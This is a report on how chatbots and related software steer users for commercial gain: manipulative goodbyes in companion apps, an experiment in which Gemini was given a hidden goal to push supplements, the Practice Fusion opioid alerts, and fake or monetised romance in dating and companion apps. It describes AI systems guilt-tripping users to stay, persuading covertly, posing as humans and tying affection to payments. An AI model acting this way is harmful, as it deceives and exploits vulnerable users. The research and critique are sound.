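The line that kept people longest did not measurably reduce goodwill. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation, which may make it especially harmful. But readers in his study rated every tactic, including that line, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed something and not minded it much.

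Users who notice the manipulation may have some protection against it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement of a talk De Freitas gave in April 2026, summarises a newer version of the research. It still puts the share of manipulative replies at over one-third, and adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

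The people who gave these ratings had read two lines about an app they had never used. Actual customers might forgive a needy companion they are fond of, or they might get much angrier with repetition.

### How extra minutes could become revenue

Longer use gives a company more chances to show advertisements and offer extras, and may make subscribers more likely to renew. A goodbye could also lead directly to a sale. A chatbot's offer of a selfie after a goodbye resembles the blurred picture that Replika showed Claire Boine to advertise its subscription. But De Freitas and colleagues recorded only one reply after each goodbye, so they can't show whether a request for payment would have followed.

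None of the experiments measured revenue. Jessie had no advertisements, shop or subscription, and participants would never use it again. A user who stays two minutes longer tonight may talk two minutes less tomorrow, in which case the operator gains nothing and still pays for the computing.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how small the direct gain could be. Suppose an app shows one advertisement for every ten messages and earns one cent per advertisement. A user who says goodbye every evening and writes 3.4 more messages each time will see about ten more advertisements a month, worth 10 cents. If the average user brings in $2 a month, driving away one user in twenty cancels the gain. The plea not to leave added only 0.7 messages, so losing one user in a hundred would cancel its gain.

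The effect on renewals, whether positive or negative, could easily matter more than these cents. A company could find out by giving some users ordinary goodbyes for several months and comparing their spending with that of other users. The comparison would also have to include trust, satisfaction and well-being, for which De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term studies, because a user who keeps paying is not necessarily better off.

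### Whether companies designed these replies

De Freitas and colleagues audited the apps' replies but leave open whether these come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers know how common they are.

The study's main evidence that a company's aims matter is Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Flourish was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. Its replies show that a companion app can let users leave without emotional pressure. But Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Among the other five, advertising income does not predict the rate of such pressure. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates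 and Chai had the lowest.

Some of the replies may reflect how the characters were written. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on services like these. A character written as jealous will probably object when the user leaves, even if the company doesn't want it to. This explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion and the researchers created a new profile for every conversation. Replika's model may have learned clingy replies from fiction in its training data or from users' reactions, or the company may have designed it to give them.

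The mix of tactics weakly suggests that companies did not carefully tune their apps' replies for engagement. A company that had tested its replies for this would presumably have settled on the fear-of-missing-out line, which kept people longest and annoyed them least. The apps more often claimed to be hurt, which was the least effective of the five tested tactics and one of the two that put people off most.

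In a less charitable reading of the products, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin count 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps. They judge that the likely intention is to increase engagement, disclosure and sales of paid features, though this too is an inference from what the apps do. Intent matters less for what happens next, because any of the five companies can repeat the audit on its own app in an afternoon, and all of them have had a reason to since 2025.

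## Steering in health care and therapy

Companion apps mostly sell time with a character. In health care, an operator can also earn money from the treatment a person chooses, and a bad choice can harm that person much more than a few lost minutes. In the clearest proven case of paid steering in medicine, a drug maker paid a medical-records company to show doctors prompts that would increase prescriptions of its opioids. That case did not involve a chatbot. The best evidence on chatbots is a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI with a hidden aim got some people to switch supplements. Without instructions to manipulate people, the AI did no better than a few short reviews on cards, and it did worse on one measure.

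### Why patients may be easier to steer

Illness leaves people with less energy to compare options. The woman who asked the wellness chatbot about sleep was exhausted and wanted something that would work that night. Fear has a similar effect, because a reassuring answer relieves a frightened person whether or not it is right. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A user who feared a heart attack would have had good reason to welcome that answer.

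Patients also usually know less than whoever advises them, and they have no reason to ask about a treatment they have never heard of. The woman with insomnia did not know that a doctor could offer her an established treatment, so she could not notice that the chatbot had left it out.

Most people are used to following medical advice, and they are usually right to. Neacșu points out that patients who trust their clinician are more likely to seek care when they need it and to keep to a treatment plan. The same habit can lead people to follow a chatbot that sounds like a clinician. *Emerging shadow health systems*, an article on European regulation, argues that users may treat personalised, confident replies as clinical advice even when the chatbot's provider says they are not.

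Finally, patients often cannot tell whether a treatment worked, because people tend to try a remedy when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Suppose 100 people buy the magnesium drink during their worst week of sleep. The drink does nothing, but 60 of them sleep better the following week, as they would have without it. The seller now has 60 satisfied customers, and if the operator trains its chatbot on users' ratings, the recommendation will also look like a success.

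The same article on regulation describes two errors that a health chatbot can make. It can present mild symptoms as serious, which leads people to book unnecessary appointments, or play down serious symptoms, so that people get treatment too late. An operator paid per booking benefits from the first error and a seller of home remedies benefits from the second, so each has little financial reason to look for the error it profits from.

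These are reasons to expect patients to be easier to steer, but researchers do not seem to have compared the effects of commercial steering on ill and healthy people. The closest large experiment used members of the public and fictional supplements.

### Choosing a supplement

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company, with 10,101 people from online crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Of these, 3,189 did a task about health, 3,309 about investments and 3,603 about public policy.

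In the health task, participants believed they were trying out a new AI health platform. They chose sleep, digestion or inflammation and read about two fictional supplements. One was more effective but had more drawbacks. For sleep, the stronger tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The gentler one took 60 to 90 minutes and had minimal side effects. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

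The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering.** The chatbot had a hidden goal of promoting one of the supplements, and its instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulative cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
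- **Information cards.** Participants had no chatbot. They read three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other.

After reading the cards or exchanging at least five messages with the chatbot, participants marked their preference again. The researchers counted a switch if someone who had preferred the other supplement crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted a stronger preference if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement moved at least half of the remaining distance to that supplement's end of the scale. For example, a person who started at 60 had to reach 80.

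Participants could also give up some or all of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. A fifth of the bonus bought three days and the whole bonus bought seven. The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to consult a health adviser about the supplement.

The percentages in this table follow from the counts in the paper's appendix. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios comparing each chatbot with the cards.

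| Outcome in the health task | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Preferred it more strongly than before | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% (1.02) | 11.0% (1.16) |
| Agreed to consult an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. With explicit steering, 271 people switched and 221 did not, so the odds were 271 ÷ 221 = 1.226. With the cards, the odds were 234 ÷ 271 = 0.863. The odds ratio is 1.226 ÷ 0.863, or 1.42. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot and the cards were equally effective.

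Explicit steering made people more likely to switch than the cards did, and the margin of error (1.11 to 1.82) excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference (margin of error 0.58 to 0.93). It also led fewer people to switch, but that difference could be due to chance.

Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on whether people gave up money. The margin for explicit steering runs from 0.87 to 1.53, so the study could have missed a modest increase. A yes to the question about the adviser is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a commitment to the supplement, but someone who wants to ask an adviser about a sleeping tablet may just be cautious.

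### Health compared with money and politics

In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then invest a small bonus in the same way. In the policy task, they considered a national issue, such as police use of facial recognition in the US, and could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. Relative to the cards, the chatbot was more effective in both of these tasks than in the health task.

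| Odds ratio against the cards (explicit / non-explicit) | Health | Finance | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 1.42 / 0.79 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 2.10 / 1.83 |
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.04 / 0.73 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.46 / 1.39 |
| Committed money | 1.16 / 1.02 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.25 / 1.25 |
| Agreed to a further step | 1.07 / 1.05 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.34 / 1.25 |

When the chatbot steered explicitly, 55% of people switched in the health task, compared with 65% in finance and about 49% in public policy. These figures do not support the conclusion that people are more careful about their health than about their money or their politics. It is not surprising that more people switched on supplements than on policies, since they had only just heard of the supplements and may have held their political views for years.

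The odds ratios were low in health largely because the cards worked so well there. They led 46% of people to switch, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the difference. The finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards listed arguments, whereas the health cards were presented as reviews from people who had tried the supplement, with titles such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" A few invented testimonials were about as persuasive as a leading AI model. Commercial chatbots can use testimonials too, as the one in the opening example did when it told the woman that many people in her position had found relief.

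The chatbot also performed poorly in the health task. Participants rated the non-explicit version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it most repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Because the supplement was invented, the chatbot would have had little else to write about. A chatbot that promotes a real product could cite studies and customers' experiences, so it might be considerably more persuasive, although its users could also look the product up.

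The experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds without any persuasion, because the cards were also one-sided. Another limitation is that the participants were not patients, though they picked the health topic most relevant to them. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health among the areas that still need testing.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. In the health task, Indian participants were less likely to end up with a stronger preference for the promoted supplement, but more likely to give up money for a trial and to ask for an adviser. The study does not explain why. A company that tested its health chatbot only on Americans, and only by asking their opinions, could badly misjudge how it would affect spending in India.

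### Why more manipulative messages did not bring more success

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. A language model checked each reply for eight cues, including false promises, false urgency, social pressure, and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering. The two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in the policy task.

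One likely reason a high total count of cues predicts little is that it combines cues that seem to help persuasion with cues that seem to backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in the direction the chatbot was steering them if it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to if it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information.

As in the bookshop experiment, these are only correlations, because the chatbot chose when to use each cue. It may have appealed to guilt mainly after a person had rejected its other arguments. Akbulut and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

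Ordinary arguments may also have persuaded most of the people who changed their minds. The non-explicit version had a goal and plenty to write about national policies, and any change of mind counted as a success in the study, whatever had caused it.

The counts are also uncertain. The model that checked the replies was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Errors like these can hide a real relationship between cues and outcomes.

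In health, unlike in policy, the instructions to manipulate led more people to switch. But nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so the extra switches may not have come from fear or guilt. The paper mentions the ban on misinformation and deception only for the non-explicit version. If the explicit version was free to embellish, that could have mattered a lot because there were so few facts about the supplement. Checking the health conversations for false claims would help settle the question.

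### Practice Fusion and the opioid prompts

The experiment used imaginary supplements and small bonuses. A case from before chatbots shows that companies have paid for steering in real medical care, involving much more dangerous products.

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. The alerts appeared on the doctor's screen during an appointment and suggested a test, an assessment or a treatment. Tens of thousands of health care providers used the software.

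The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how the company sold one of these alerts to an opioid manufacturer. The document calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but a later release by federal prosecutors in Vermont, *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, identifies it as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin.

By 2015, Purdue was worried because doctors had begun prescribing lower doses of opioids as the public became aware of the dangers. Practice Fusion offered an alert that would draw doctors' attention to pain. Its sales presentation named two target groups: patients who had never taken opioids, and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release drugs but less profitable for Purdue.

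A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional revenue. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," he told colleagues. They would explain the return on investment to the client in person instead. The two companies had also discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it.

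Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. According to the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Meanwhile, Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. At their request, Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the list of treatments. Its chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

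The finished alert had three steps:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a detailed questionnaire about the pain.
3. It then told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options. "Opioid therapy", including the extended-release kind, was on the menu alongside physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist.

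The alert steered doctors without claiming that opioids were the best option. It repeatedly raised the subject of pain, and its menu listed a drug of last resort as one ordinary choice among several. At the time, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies had read the agency's guideline while developing the alert, but they left these recommendations out.

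The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, costing Purdue less than half a cent each time. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were shifting towards extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's own data also showed that these drugs did worst at reducing pain. Only 39% of patients on them had lower pain scores afterwards, though these patients may have had more serious conditions to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

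The evidence of payment and intent is stronger than the evidence of how many prescriptions the alert caused. According to the Statement of Facts, the alert led to additional prescriptions, and doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The document does not say how much higher. Doctors who saw the alert probably had more patients in pain, so some of the difference may have existed without it.

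In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including over $26 million for the criminal case, and the government agreed to defer prosecution if the company met certain conditions. In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal crimes, including conspiring with Practice Fusion to violate the law against kickbacks.

Other accusations against Practice Fusion remain unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* mentions thirteen more arrangements in which drug companies allegedly paid for alerts to increase their sales. The company settled these claims without a court ruling. EHRIntelligence's *US Attorney Alleges EHR Vendor Practice Fusion Violated DPA* reports that prosecutors later accused the company of breaking its agreement with them and have since resolved that allegation.

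A sponsored health chatbot could do the same thing with fewer obstacles. Practice Fusion had to influence trained doctors, who could ignore the menu, whereas a chatbot can address patients directly. Practice Fusion's alert also had fixed wording that investigators could read, while a chatbot writes a different reply for each patient. Investigators also had the company's emails, which showed what the alert was for. Without such records, a menu that included opioids could have looked like a poorly designed attempt to help patients in pain. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine*, the Vermont prosecutors' release on the settlement, links to more than 400 documents from the case.

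### Commercial health and therapy chatbots

Investigators do not yet seem to have proved in any public case that a chatbot recommended a treatment because someone had paid for it, but the conditions for such a case exist. According to the eClinicalMedicine editorial, OpenAI reports that over 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. Practice Fusion's alert appeared about that many times in almost three years.

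ChatGPT also carries advertising. *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (Backholer and Ciriello, 2026) describes a plan to show ads to users of the free version and the cheap "Go" subscription, but not to Pro, Business or Enterprise subscribers. People who cannot afford a doctor are probably more likely than others to use the versions with ads, although OpenAI's policy is to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health.

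Chatbots can give harmful medical advice. The editorial cites a study of four major chatbots that left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and recommended water for infants, which is unsafe. But there is no sign that anyone profited from these answers, so they are evidence of error rather than steering.

OpenAI stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Neacșu calculates is about 1.3 million people. In *Advertising to the distressed*, a BMJ blog post from April 2026, Gross and van Kolfschooten object to advertising in this setting, arguing that people confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend or therapist, while the platform makes money from collecting and analysing what they write. This is a good reason to keep advertising out of such conversations,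 but it is an argument about the business model, and they do not document an advertiser exploiting a particular user's distress.

Other warnings use invented examples. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) describes a fictional user who discusses symptoms of depression with ChatGPT and gets advertising in return. Backholer and Ciriello imagine advertisements for alcohol or gambling next to everyday questions, such as how to wind down after work. The second example is more worrying because the question does not mention health, so a filter for sensitive topics could miss it even if the person asking is trying to stop drinking. Researchers could test this by asking such questions from many accounts and recording which advertisements appear.

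Companies that offer therapy chatbots are often selling the chatbot itself. Neacșu warns that they can optimise these systems to hold people's attention even when stepping away would be healthier. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on mental health, adds that a chatbot that keeps agreeing with users may weaken their ability to correct themselves, which could keep them coming back. Both claims are plausible, but neither source shows that a therapy company has done this on purpose. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps, the only wellness app, Flourish, never pressured users to stay, although one app is weak evidence about others.

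Steering of this kind would be hard to recognise in therapy, because many patients give up too early. A message such as "You haven't checked in for three days" might help a depressed user continue with useful exercises, but it also protects the operator's subscription income. If users whose symptoms have gone receive as many reminders as users who are still ill, and the chatbot never suggests that they could stop using it, the reminders probably serve the company more than the patient.

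The timing of an offer can also pressure users unintentionally. Suppose a therapy app allows twenty free messages a day. Someone having a panic attack may use them up in half an hour and then see an offer to subscribe. The price may be fair and the offer honest, but it appears when the user is least able to think about it. An operator could avoid this by lifting the limit whenever a user seems to be in crisis.

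### Persuasion meant to help patients

Public health bodies also use chatbots to influence people's decisions, often for good reasons. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people became more willing to get vaccinated after a chatbot answered their objections. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* treats vaccine chatbots as an early example of both the promise of such systems and the risk that they spread inaccurate information.

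Trzebiński and colleagues tested whether a caring manner makes a vaccination chatbot more persuasive. The 196 participants were unvaccinated adults in Belgium, and the chatbot matched each of their questions to one of 181 prepared answers. For half of the participants, it also expressed understanding and supported their autonomy by taking their side and not pushing them. The researchers expected this to help because people tend to resist advice that they feel threatens their freedom. The researchers also varied whether an expert or a layperson endorsed the chatbot.

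When the chatbot answered most questions, its caring manner made no significant difference to how free people felt to decide for themselves. When it often replied that it did not understand, people who had the caring version felt less free, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This seemed to make them less willing to use the chatbot again or recommend it, and there was weaker evidence that it also made them less inclined to get vaccinated. The expert's endorsement had no effect, so such an endorsement may not be enough to transfer people's trust in clinicians to a chatbot.

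The experiment was small, and the researchers did not control how often the chatbot failed. People who asked unusual or hostile questions may have had more failures and also liked the chatbot less for other reasons. Most participants were still waiting for a vaccination invitation, and only five had refused an appointment, so the results provide little evidence about how to persuade people who are firmly opposed.

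The vaccination chatbot and the one that sold the magnesium drink both used sympathy to influence a decision about health. But experts could check all 181 of the vaccination chatbot's answers before anyone read them, users could ask it about the risks, and it earned no commission when they agreed. Supporting someone's autonomy also means little if the choice is rigged. A sales chatbot could hide the best treatment from the woman with insomnia and then assure her that the decision was entirely hers, which would probably make her resist less.

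The chatbot in the Belgian experiment admitted when it could not answer, which warned users that its sympathy had no substance. Today's language models seldom admit this. They can produce a fluent and relevant reply to almost any question, even when the reply is wrong or paid for, so a caring manner may backfire much less often than it did in 2021.

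## Steering in dating and artificial romance

People looking for love may encounter commercial software that poses as a human match, acts openly as an artificial partner, or gives advice about real dates. Users want different things in each case, and the company's interests conflict with theirs at different points.

| Role of the software | What the user wants | What the firm sells | When the two conflict |
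|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a human match | A real person who is interested in them | The right to read and answer messages | The user pays to answer a message that no interested person wrote |
| Acting openly as a partner | Affection, company or sexual conversation | Subscriptions, extra features and gifts for the character | The character's affection becomes a way to ask for money |
| Advising on real dates | A good date, and often a relationship that makes the app unnecessary | Subscriptions and extra visibility | A good match would end the subscription |

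The evidence is strongest for fake matches presented as real people, which US authorities documented in detail years before today's chatbots existed. Researchers have recorded many sales techniques in apps with AI partners, but have not measured how much these increase users' spending. The case against dating assistants is based only on companies' incentives.

### Fake admirers before language models

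The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the US, brought its first case against an online dating service in 2014. JDI Dating, a company based in England, ran 18 websites where anyone could create a free profile. According to the FTC (2014), new users soon received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby. Almost all of these came from computer-generated profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids". Users could not reply without a paid membership, which cost $10 to $30 a month. The FTC added in a blog post about the case that free members also had to pay to see a picture at full size or read certain messages.

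JDI disclosed that a profile was fake with a small "v" inside a "C", which the FTC thought users were unlikely to see, much less understand. Memberships renewed automatically unless the user cancelled at least 48 hours before the term ended. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 in redress and to tell potential members clearly about any virtual profiles. It did not admit wrongdoing, as ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles* notes.

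About five in six of the 19 million US profiles on Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people who want an affair, were male. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how the site's staff created "engager profiles" from the details and photographs of members who had been inactive for at least a year. In 2014 the site had 28,417 of these profiles, all but three of them female. The engager profiles sent winks, stock messages and automated replies.

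According to the FTC, the engager profiles wrote to members who had no credits and would have to pay to reply. The company would have had little reason to single out these members if it had only wanted the site to look busy. In July 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that the company confirmed it had used bots and said it had stopped entirely by late 2015. That December, Fortune (2016) reported that the company neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

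The case against Match Group, which owns Match.com and Tinder, concerned messages from actual scammers. When somebody contacted a free user of Match.com, the company emailed that user lines such as "You caught his eye" and encouraged them to subscribe to see who it was. In a lawsuit filed in September 2019, the FTC alleged that millions of the contacts behind these emails came from accounts that Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent. Match allegedly blocked messages from suspect accounts to its paying subscribers while using them to advertise subscriptions to free users.

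By Match's own analysis, over about two years people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an email about a fraudulent contact. Some of these people would have subscribed anyway, so the figure does not show how many subscriptions the emails caused. Match denied the allegations. It accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data", according to ABC News' *FTC accuses Match.com of tricking people into buying paid subscriptions* (2019).

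In March 2022 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the claims about the emails under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users write. No court ever decided whether the emails had misled people. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains that the judge saw the harm in the scammers' messages, not in the automatic emails that advertised them. The court record on PacerMonitor shows that he dismissed these claims "with prejudice", so the FTC could not simply file them again.

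In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle the rest of the case. The FTC lists the remaining charges as offering a misleading guarantee, locking out customers who had disputed a bill, and making it hard to cancel. Match "admits no liability", according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). The $14 million was therefore not a penalty for fake love interests.

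### From a flattering message to a payment

At JDI, the path from a compliment to a payment had five steps:

1. The user created a free profile with photographs and personal information.
2. A flattering message arrived, apparently from someone nearby.
3. The site blocked any reply until the user paid.
4. The user paid, and only then had a chance to find out whether the admirer existed.
5. The membership renewed every time it ran out, until the user managed to cancel.

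Ashley Madison and Match used much the same sequence, though Match's emails also hid the sender's identity. This works partly by making people curious, as the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment did when it told people who were leaving that it had "one more thing" to say.

The company also knows more than the user does about who sent the message. Suppose a man would pay $40 to reach a woman who is really interested in him, and a membership that has no other use to him costs $30. It is worth buying only if at least 75% of such messages are genuine (30 ÷ 40). If only 10% are, the membership is worth $4 to him. The company can estimate that share from its own records, while the man can only judge whether the message sounds sincere.

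These older systems could do little after the payment. Stock messages soon disappoint a subscriber who wants to talk, and the subscriber may cancel. A language model could keep the conversation going for months and give the subscriber a reason to pay for each new stage. None of the FTC's dating cases involved a language model used this way, but one small experiment tested whether people would trust such a partner.

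In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance fraud, which is a crime rather than lawful selling. They had 22 volunteers text with two partners for seven days without telling them that one was an AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. By the end, participants trusted the AI more than the human. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human.

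The gap is large, but it could have several causes. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, and ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Participants also believed both partners were human, so the result may not apply to people who knowingly choose an AI partner.

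### The complaint against Replika

Replika's users know that their partner is software. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC in a complaint to investigate Luka, the company behind the app. The groups' claims are allegations. Anyone can send the FTC such a complaint, whereas the FTC itself filed the lawsuits against Match and Ashley Madison.

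TJLP (2025) alleges that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical research had confirmed, misstated scientific studies, and used testimonials from people who did not exist. The groups also allege that the app's human-like design makes users emotionally dependent on it.

*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the groups also allege that a Replika character sends the user a blurred "romantic" image, and that clicking it opens an offer to buy the premium version. They further allege that characters suggest upgrading at especially emotional or sexually charged points in a conversation. Sam Hiner, director of the Young People's Alliance, accused the app of "love-bombing" users with very intimate messages early on to get them hooked.

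Chow cites a 2023 study that supports part of this. It found that Replika's characters tried to speed up the relationship by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and that users became attached in as little as two weeks. The blurred image also matches what Claire Boine saw within minutes of downloading the app.

Replika did not respond to Chow's repeated requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered some earlier criticism by telling the Washington Post that nobody can account for everything people say in chat, and that the technology had improved a great deal. Her answer is a reasonable defence of a chatbot's stray remark but a poor defence of a blurred picture that leads to a payment screen, because somebody has to build the screen and connect the picture to it.

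The claim about timing is harder to judge because the timing may have an innocent explanation. If the free version does not include romance, a user who asks for romance will naturally see an offer to upgrade. To tell the difference, researchers could hold many conversations in which the user never requests a paid feature, make half emotional and half dull, and count the offers. If offers appeared in 30% of the emotional conversations and 10% of the dull ones, the user's emotions would probably be triggering some of them.

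The FTC does not seem to have announced any result of the complaint, so nobody has publicly established whether these practices broke the law or how many users paid because of them.

### Gifts, levels and paid intimacy

Companion apps also sell romance openly. Mozilla's privacy review *Replika* describes how users could pay to change their relationship status to "Romantic Partner", which unlocked new topics and voice calls. Charging for an extra feature is not deceptive. The conflict begins when the character seems to want the user to pay, because the user may then feel that refusing would hurt or disappoint it.

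The best evidence on such techniques comes from *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the audit in which the AI Accountability Lab counted 276 dark patterns. The team examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They opened new accounts and followed a script, first without paying and then with purchased currency and a subscription. Two researchers independently marked the dark patterns they saw after signing up, then compared notes.

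The apps connected the relationship to the shop in several ways:

- **Levels.** Linky, Paradot and Replika measured the user's relationship with a character in levels. Certain actions raised the level and unlocked features such as more "intimacy".
- **Gifts.** In Replika, users could buy things for their character, which reacted with positive feelings. The character also stood in the background of the screen that offered a subscription.
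- **Memories.** Paradot informed the user that it was creating memories. When the user clicked to see them, an offer to upgrade appeared first.
- **Daily rewards.** Linky placed free daily currency on its subscription screen, so that people who came to collect it would probably see the offer every day.

All five apps had their own currency, which makes prices harder to follow. If a dress for the character costs 130 coins, for example, and the app sells coins only in packs of 100 for $5, the user has to buy two packs for $10. The 70 coins left over are worth $3.50 but can be spent only in the app, which gives the user a reason to shop there again. Linky also let users spend currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others, which Rauh and colleagues describe as gambling.

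When a user buys a gift for a character, the operator keeps the money and, unlike with a gift to a person, nobody receives anything. Many users surely understand this and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy buying clothes for a video game character. The researchers disagreed about whether a character's thanks after a purchase counted as a dark pattern. Shop assistants also thank customers, but users may buy gifts hoping the character will love them, which is not usually why people buy things in a shop.

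Linky also came close to passing software off as a human match. It let real people message each other, but it also sent the researchers large numbers of unsolicited messages, some sexual, without making clear which came from people and which from AI characters. This resembles JDI's Virtual Cupids, but Rauh and colleagues do not show that Linky used the confusion to sell replies.

The total of 276 is a poor measure of how harmful the apps are, because a tiny button for declining an offer counts the same as a paywall in front of a character's memories. Rauh and colleagues also defined dark patterns without requiring any intention to manipulate. They saw only the first days of use, from an account registered as male and interested in women, and they did not measure what real users spent. Their audit shows that popular apps use these techniques on new users, but not how well the techniques work.

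The operator can also take intimacy away. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) tells of a Replika user named Butterworth, who had "married" his character, Lily Rose, in the app. Replika removed erotic roleplay, and early in February 2023 the character began to rebuff him. He was devastated and described her as a shell of her former self. The company was not trying to sell him anything then, but his distress shows how much a user might pay to keep a partner if an operator charged for it.

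Some sellers use a real person's name. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie began selling conversations with an AI version of herself for a dollar a minute. Charging by the minute gives the seller an unusually direct reason to prolong every conversation. Her customers knew they were talking to an AI, but subscribers on creator platforms such as OnlyFans may not know who is writing to them. Agencies have hired people to chat and sell in a creator's name, and a language model could do this more cheaply.

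A subscriber in that position would be paying for the attention of a real woman who may never have seen the conversation. Because she exists, unlike a Virtual Cupid, checking her identity would not reveal the deception. There is little systematic evidence on how often AI does this work or how much it sells. Any estimate would need the agencies' records, because subscribers and researchers cannot tell from a fluent message who wrote it.

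### Assistants for real dates

Dating apps have added AI that helps users date each other rather than taking the place of a partner. In January 2025, Match Group's Hinge introduced a feature that comments on users' profile answers. In September 2025, Facebook Dating added a chatbot that looks for matches that users describe in their own words, suggests date ideas and helps improve profiles.

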